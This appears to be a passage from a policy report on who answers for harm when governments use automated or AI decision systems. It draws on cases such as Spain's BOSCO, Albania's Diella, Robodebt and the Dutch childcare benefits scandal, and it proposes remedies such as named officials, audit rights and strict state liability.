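A Spanish court case concerned access to the source code of BOSCO, a rule-based program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on electricity. The transparency organisation Civio found that BOSCO turned down some people who were entitled to it, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed that disclosure could endanger intellectual property and security.

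In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The court treated access as part of the public's right to examine how the state makes decisions, and held that the risks the government cited did not justify refusal. The program continued to assess applicants during the seven years Civio waited.

Source code is very useful for checking a program like BOSCO, and would have been equally useful for Robodebt, because a reader can compare each rule with the law. The code for a trained model may show only how it was trained, while its behaviour depends on the data and the resulting weights. An agency that rents a large language model from a supplier may have neither the data nor the weights to disclose, so outsiders would need permission to test the system with their own cases.

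### Public registers

People can only ask for a system's code if they know the system exists. The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 but did not at first require agencies to use it. In 2024 the Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations, and only 5% of them were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems.

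The United Kingdom has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, its data and the human role. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 they had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

In 2026 there were still complaints that the public could not examine much of what the government buys. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, cites more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. These figures cannot show how many entries are missing, because a contract is not the same as a system and many of the contracts may cover tools that affect nobody's rights. The paper argues that public-sector AI currently gets no meaningful scrutiny and that individuals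 should not have to find unlawful systems themselves. It calls for regular audits, which could also give courts expert technical evidence, and for an independent authority with enforcement powers.

Even a complete register would give outsiders only the information that agencies chose to include. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, still leaves out the results of the pilot that ended the project. An auditor could compare entries with purchasing records and test results, and parliament could refuse to fund any high-risk system without a current entry.

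A register would have helped the people whose data SyRI processed much more than those who received a Robodebt notice. By early 2017 journalists, lawyers and the Ombudsman knew that Robodebt existed and that it averaged income, but there was no body that could examine the rule and stop it.

### Using AI to examine agencies

Outside bodies also have to understand the information they obtain. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could help American courts and Congress do this. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the more technical their work becomes, the harder it is for judges and politicians to oversee. Courts have responded by demanding more records and reasons, which are themselves a burden to produce. For example, regulators spent three years changing one number in an air-pollution standard, which involved processing 700,000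 comments and writing a 200-page explanation.

AI could search such a record, put technical material into ordinary language and point out the assumptions behind a conclusion. A judge could then question the agency's reasoning instead of only checking that it had followed the procedure. Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves:

- The agency keeps a dossier on each system, with its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, as part of the record that a court can review.
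- If an update changes a system so much that it in effect amends the rule the system applies, the agency has to go through a new legal process.
- Courts give weight to an agency's use of AI because the agency has audited it against set standards, and not simply because the agency has expertise.

The dossier would have helped in most of the cases above. The rule on updates would also help the invented city, where a new version of the model could change who loses benefits without any change in the law. Caputo accepts that the tools would need testing and legal safeguards in each field, and considers AI that could verify the substance of an agency's decisions more speculative.

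In the Robodebt case, software could have sorted the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year and shown managers, or the Ombudsman, that the same objection to averaging kept succeeding. But it could not have analysed the lawyers' instructions that officials withheld. The scheme was not hard to understand either, since government lawyers had identified the flaw before it began.

AI would also add its own errors to the review, such as summaries that omit an important document. If the court and the agency use the same underlying model, both may miss the same mistake, much as the backup at NATS repeated the fault in the main system. A court could reduce this risk by using a different model and having staff check its claims against the original documents.

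Whether courts should defer to an audit depends heavily on what the auditors checked. Glenn's 2017 report was independent and careful, and it found Robodebt's calculations accurate on the information available. A court that gave weight to that finding would have been less likely to stop the scheme, unless the audit standard had also required a check that the averaging rule was lawful.

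## Who answers when an AI-run service does harm

An audit or a court ruling can establish that a service harmed people but leave open who has to answer for it. Under Bovens's definition, accountability needs an actor who must explain its conduct, a forum that can judge that conduct, and possible consequences for the actor. When accountability fails, the remedy depends on which of these is missing.

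| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Nobody is named as responsible for the system | An actor for the forum to question |
| Many people contributed and none decided the outcome | An actor whose own conduct explains the harm |
| The reviewer takes the blame | Consequences for the people who controlled the system |
| A contract or trade secret protects the vendor | An explanation of how the system reached its result |
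| A committee only advised | A duty on the agency to answer the advice |
| The state is immune from prosecution | A criminal court's power to impose consequences |

### Shared fault and misplaced blame

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. When a decision relies on software, developers and vendors contribute too. Suppose the invented city's web team redesigns the application form without telling the people who maintain the model, the maintainers skip a test, and the vendor's software accepts values it should reject. As a result, the model makes 750 faulty decisions. Any one of the three could have prevented the harm by acting properly, so each can truthfully say that the harm also depended on the other two.

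A forum can hold more than one party to account for the same harm. It can ask whether the web team gave the warning it owed, whether the maintainers ran the required test, and whether the vendor met its specification. But someone has to have written those duties down beforehand. If no rule required the web team to warn anyone, the forum can instead question the manager who should have made one.

Blame can also fall on the human operator who was closest to the accident but had little control over the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

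In one of the clearest examples, which involved a private company, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but she had not designed the software or disabled the emergency braking.

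The invented city could do the same to its caseworkers. If it hired only six reviewers, they would have under eight minutes per flag. The record of each wrongly stopped payment would show a reviewer's signature but not the name of the manager who decided how many reviewers to hire. Before blaming a reviewer, a forum should establish whether that person had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake.

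### Vendors and trade secrets

Houston's school district used a statistical model from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and considered the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated the code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and let their claim go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal the code, since the district could instead stop basing dismissals on secret scores. The district settled and agreed not to use the scores for dismissals while nobody could check them.

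The teachers could win without learning how the model worked because their public employer owed them an explanation, regardless of what its contract with SAS allowed. The agency, which chose the vendor, is then responsible for the consequences of the vendor's secrecy.

Secrecy did far more damage at the British Post Office, whose branches used Horizon, conventional accounting software from Fujitsu. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, in cases that involved Horizon data. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in the software. When sub-postmasters sued, the Post Office resisted disclosing the log, partly by arguing that it belonged to Fujitsu. The Post Office had a reason not to look at the log, since its prosecutions relied on the software. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls.

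Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. Under that cap, if a city paid its vendor €500,000 a year and an error cost €3 million to put right, taxpayers would pay €2.5 million even if the vendor were entirely to blame.

### Albania's AI minister

In Albania it was unclear from the start who would answer for the decisions of Diella, an AI system presented as a government minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it to a congress of his Socialist Party as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella "step by step", until procurement was entirely free of corruption, according to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba*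 (2025).

In other accounts of the plan, the software had much less power. Rama said the government was using Diella to process data quickly and was not delegating final decisions to it, according to Digi24, which relayed a report by the Spanish newspaper El País. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a system that would help draft tender terms, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' documents. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage.

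That would make Diella an adviser, but one that influences who can win, because eligibility criteria can exclude a company before anyone compares prices.

#### What Diella does

A year later, Diella's part in procurement was still mostly a plan. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were only just ready. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Deutsche Welle that there was no public evidence that Diella had begun making decisions autonomously.

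The government has since presented a new model of centralised procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. The Media and Information Agency's undated statement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

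Diella's documented work is on the services portal. A video message issued in its name claimed that Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with more than 160,000 documents, and described procurement as a new task (24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). None of these accounts identifies a tender that Diella has decided.

#### The investigation of its developer

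Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. In December 2025, special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime placed its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors suspect Karçanaj and her deputy of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, and accuse two businessmen of intimidating competitors into withdrawing their appeals. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over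 tender case* also reports that prosecutors seized assets worth €40 million from five suspects.

These are allegations, and Vanguardia reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself to commit irregularities. The case still matters for the system's design because whoever controls the software could influence the criteria it proposes and the records it keeps. If AKSHI also held the only logs, an auditor would have to get the evidence from the agency under suspicion.

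#### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The party argued that only real people may hold government office, that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens, and that the president had created a ministerial structure without a legal basis.

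The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the contested provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and were not general rules that it could review in this kind of case. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified a power of their own that the decrees infringed.

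According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges nevertheless described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court added that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official that legally holds the power. Institutions that use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.

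Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had examined questions nobody had asked. The ruling is therefore not a finding that the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out.

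The ruling makes it much harder for an Albanian official to blame Diella. If a public body wrongly excluded a bidder on Diella's advice, it would have to defend the exclusion as its own decision. It is less clear who would answer for a software fault that affected many tenders. The decrees suggest it would be Rama, who answers to a parliament where his party has a majority. Vanguardia reports that nobody has made a specific person legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

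A lawsuit over Diella's face shows that people can already take its creators to court. The actor Anila Bisha says she let the government use her image and voice for an assistant on e-Albania, but not for a minister. She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama himself, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government calls the suit unfounded. Bisha knew her image was being used and had a contract to rely on, but a company that lost a tender might not know that software had proposed the criterion that excluded it.

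### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, harm continued for years even though everybody knew which agency was responsible. Parents there receive childcare benefit in advance from a division of the tax administration and pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The administration held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to none of the benefit.

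Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and a mother owed €2,000. If she could prove only €1,500 of her share, the administration would reclaim the full €10,000, not €500. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

#### What the risk model did

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

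The model increased some parents' chances of a check, but it did not set the amount they had to repay. People also selected many of the victims without using it. After a benefit fraud involving Bulgarian migrants became a political scandal in 2013, special teams investigated whole childcare agencies. In one case, officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they all used the same agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

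Blaming the scandal on an algorithm is therefore misleading. A model without the nationality indicator would have spread the checks more fairly, but the mother in the example would still have owed €10,000 if officials had checked her. Under a proportionate rule she would have owed €500, whatever had led to the check.

#### Who faced consequences

The government had several warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly towards families in the investigation of one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. In August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same families and also recommended compensation.

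*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published by a parliamentary committee in December 2020, criticised the tax administration and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh law, and the courts, which had upheld it. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This was a modest political consequence, because an election was due two months later. Mark Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister.

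In 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported possible offences by the tax administration, but in January 2021 prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The tax administration is part of the state, which the courts treat as immune from prosecution, and prosecutors saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. They thought politicians should answer for the matter.

The state's immunity from prosecution is justified on the grounds that ministers already answer to parliament, but in this case parliament had helped cause the harm. Prosecuting the state might have forced a public examination of the evidence, though a fine would have achieved little. When the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, the money in effect moved from one part of the state to another.

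#### Compensation

The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the actual loss, and later cancelled many of the victims' debts. Parents with greater losses could ask for more. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and officials recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

A fixed sum meant that parents did not have to prove what they had lost through years of debt. But officials first had to decide who qualified, and families with the most complicated losses often waited years for a full assessment. The sum was more than some parents had lost and far too little for others who had lost their homes or health.

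### Do learning systems leave nobody responsible?

People made the choices that caused most of the Dutch harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that with some software there may be no such people. He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. The programmer of a fixed program wrote its rules and can, at least in principle, foresee what it will do.

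A learning system changes its behaviour in response to experience, even after it leaves its maker. Nobody can read the rules a neural network has learned as they could read a program. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will also make some mistakes as part of learning. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame, and that the machine cannot be blamed either. Society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

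This argument doesn't apply to most of the public failures so far. People wrote the rules in Robodebt and most of those in MiDAS, and they could have worked out what those rules would do. Many trained models also stay fixed while in use. Rotterdam's fraud model learned from old cases, but an auditor could test it before the city applied it to anyone.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap would come from human choices, not from the complexity of the machine. Officials can refuse to use a system they cannot fully predict. If they use it, they are responsible for taking the risk, even if they could not have foreseen a particular mistake.

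The invented city's figures support Johnson. The tests show that the model will flag about 4,900 honest applicants next month, though nobody can say in advance which ones. An official who lets the model stop payments therefore knows roughly how many people will suffer, and that knowledge is enough to require a justification.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. It may then be unfair to blame anyone, but the agency can still have a duty to explain the failure and compensate those harmed, since neither duty depends on wrongdoing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci similarly distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in public accountability in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

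#### Review at the end of the chain

If responsibility lies with the people who chose the system, a reviewer who signs individual decisions cannot take it on for them. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls the belief that a reviewer can do this the "oversight fallacy". By the time a reviewer sees a result, other people have chosen the system's goal, its data and the trade-offs between competing aims, and the reviewer can correct the result but cannot change those choices.

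Santoro, a professor of management, imagines a city that lets a platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and set its own intermediate goals. Investment then shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols increase where officers have recorded the most incidents, so they record even more there. No single decision looks wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform balanced its goals. Residents complain to elected politicians about priorities that became fixed when the city designed and authorised the system.

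He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness to give up for efficiency. The Dutch rule was a political error in this sense. A perfect reviewer could have cleared every parent the model wrongly flagged, but the mother who was €500 short would still have owed €10,000.

Santoro wants governments to build limits into a system before they use it, covering what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it must refer a case to a person, and when the agency must review it or shut it down. His argument goes too far if it suggests that later review achieves little. He cites Allegheny County's child-welfare tool as a form of delegated authority, but hotline workers there were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Limits set in advance would also not help an applicant whose protected address the model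 misread, unless someone opened the file.

### Testing the repairs

#### A named official

Naming an official gives an oversight body someone to question. This would have done little about Robodebt, because the responsible ministers and department heads were known from the start. It would help more with Diella, because the prime minister doesn't work closely enough with the software to explain a faulty tender criterion.

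The official who answers for harm must control the decisions that can cause it. In the city, this is the person who sets the score that triggers a flag, decides how many reviewers to hire and can stop the model. If the city names a junior project manager instead, it creates another moral crumple zone. The official should also have to give evidence after changing jobs, because inquiries often start years later. The Royal Commission into Robodebt began seven years after the scheme did.

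#### Contract rights to logs and audit

If the contract required the vendor to give the agency access to its logs, test results and engineers, the agency would have the means to explain a decision, which Houston's school district lacked. The vendor should also have to disclose known faults, and these duties should continue after the contract ends.

In the Horizon case, the Post Office had little interest in obtaining evidence that would undermine its own prosecutions, so the agency should not be the only one with access to the records. The city's contract should let the public auditor obtain them directly and let a court's expert examine them under a duty of confidentiality. The cap on the vendor's liability should not apply to faults that the vendor knew about and concealed.

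Small cities may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A national government could require them in every public purchase of high-risk AI, so that vendors could not avoid them by selling to weaker customers.

#### Strict state liability

Under strict liability, the state pays for the harm without the victim having to prove that anyone was careless. This suits harm with many contributors, since the victim does not have to work out whether the web team, the maintainers or the vendor was at fault. The state can then recover some of the money from the vendor.

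The EU's new product liability rules offer little to victims of a wrong benefits decision. They make software producers strictly liable for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, destroyed property and medically recognised psychological harm. They do not cover purely financial losses, such as a missed month of benefits.

Strict liability still needs a definition of a wrong decision. If it covered only unlawful decisions, it would have given most Dutch parents nothing before October 2019, because the highest court considered the all-or-nothing rule lawful. A wider rule could cover any loss that was clearly out of proportion to the person's mistake, but judges would then have to decide which losses qualified.

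The source of compensation also matters. If it comes from the benefits programme's budget, managers have a reason to prevent errors, but future claimants may get a worse service. If it comes from the treasury, the service keeps its money, but managers feel less pressure to prevent errors.

#### Automatic redress

An agency that compensates only people who complain can save money by leaving errors uncorrected. Suppose that each month officials in the invented city spend 20 minutes on each of 5,700 flags, and 1,960 honest applicants still lose their payments. Suppose also that spending 40 minutes per flag would cut that number to 980. The extra 1,900 hours would cost €76,000 a month at €40 an hour.

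If the city owed €100 to everyone whose payment it wrongly stopped, better review would save it €98,000 a month in compensation, more than the review would cost. If only one in five victims claimed, the saving would fall to €19,600 and the city would lose money by improving the review. At that claim rate, compensation would have to be nearly €390 per person for better review to pay for itself.

To pay people automatically, though, the city has to know whom it harmed. Re-examining all 2,680 stopped payments at 40 minutes each would take about 1,790 hours, almost as long as the better review would have taken before the payments stopped. Automatic redress works best when one fault affects many people in the same way, as the income fault did, because the city can rerun the old applications to find out whom to pay. Robodebt's settlement, by contrast, excluded anyone who had not registered.

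#### A duty to answer advice

A law could forbid an agency from launching a system until the agency has publicly answered each of a committee's recommendations. The official who controls the budget should give the answer and, if the agency rejects a recommendation, say what it will do instead. When Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop work on Smart Check, this rule would have required the city to explain publicly why it was acceptable to score every applicant to find a few.

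An agency could meet the duty with a standard paragraph, so the auditor or a committee of elected members should be able to send back an evasive answer. They could do this without taking over the decision to launch.

The most important warnings in the Dutch and Australian cases came from government lawyers, not committees. Publishing all internal legal advice could make lawyers less frank, or lead officials to ask for advice only by telephone. A narrower rule would require officials who send a proposal to ministers to state whether a government lawyer had doubted its legality, and to attach that advice in confidence. Under this rule, officials would have had to disclose the 2014 warning in Robodebt's Cabinet paper, and an official who left it out would have broken a specific duty.
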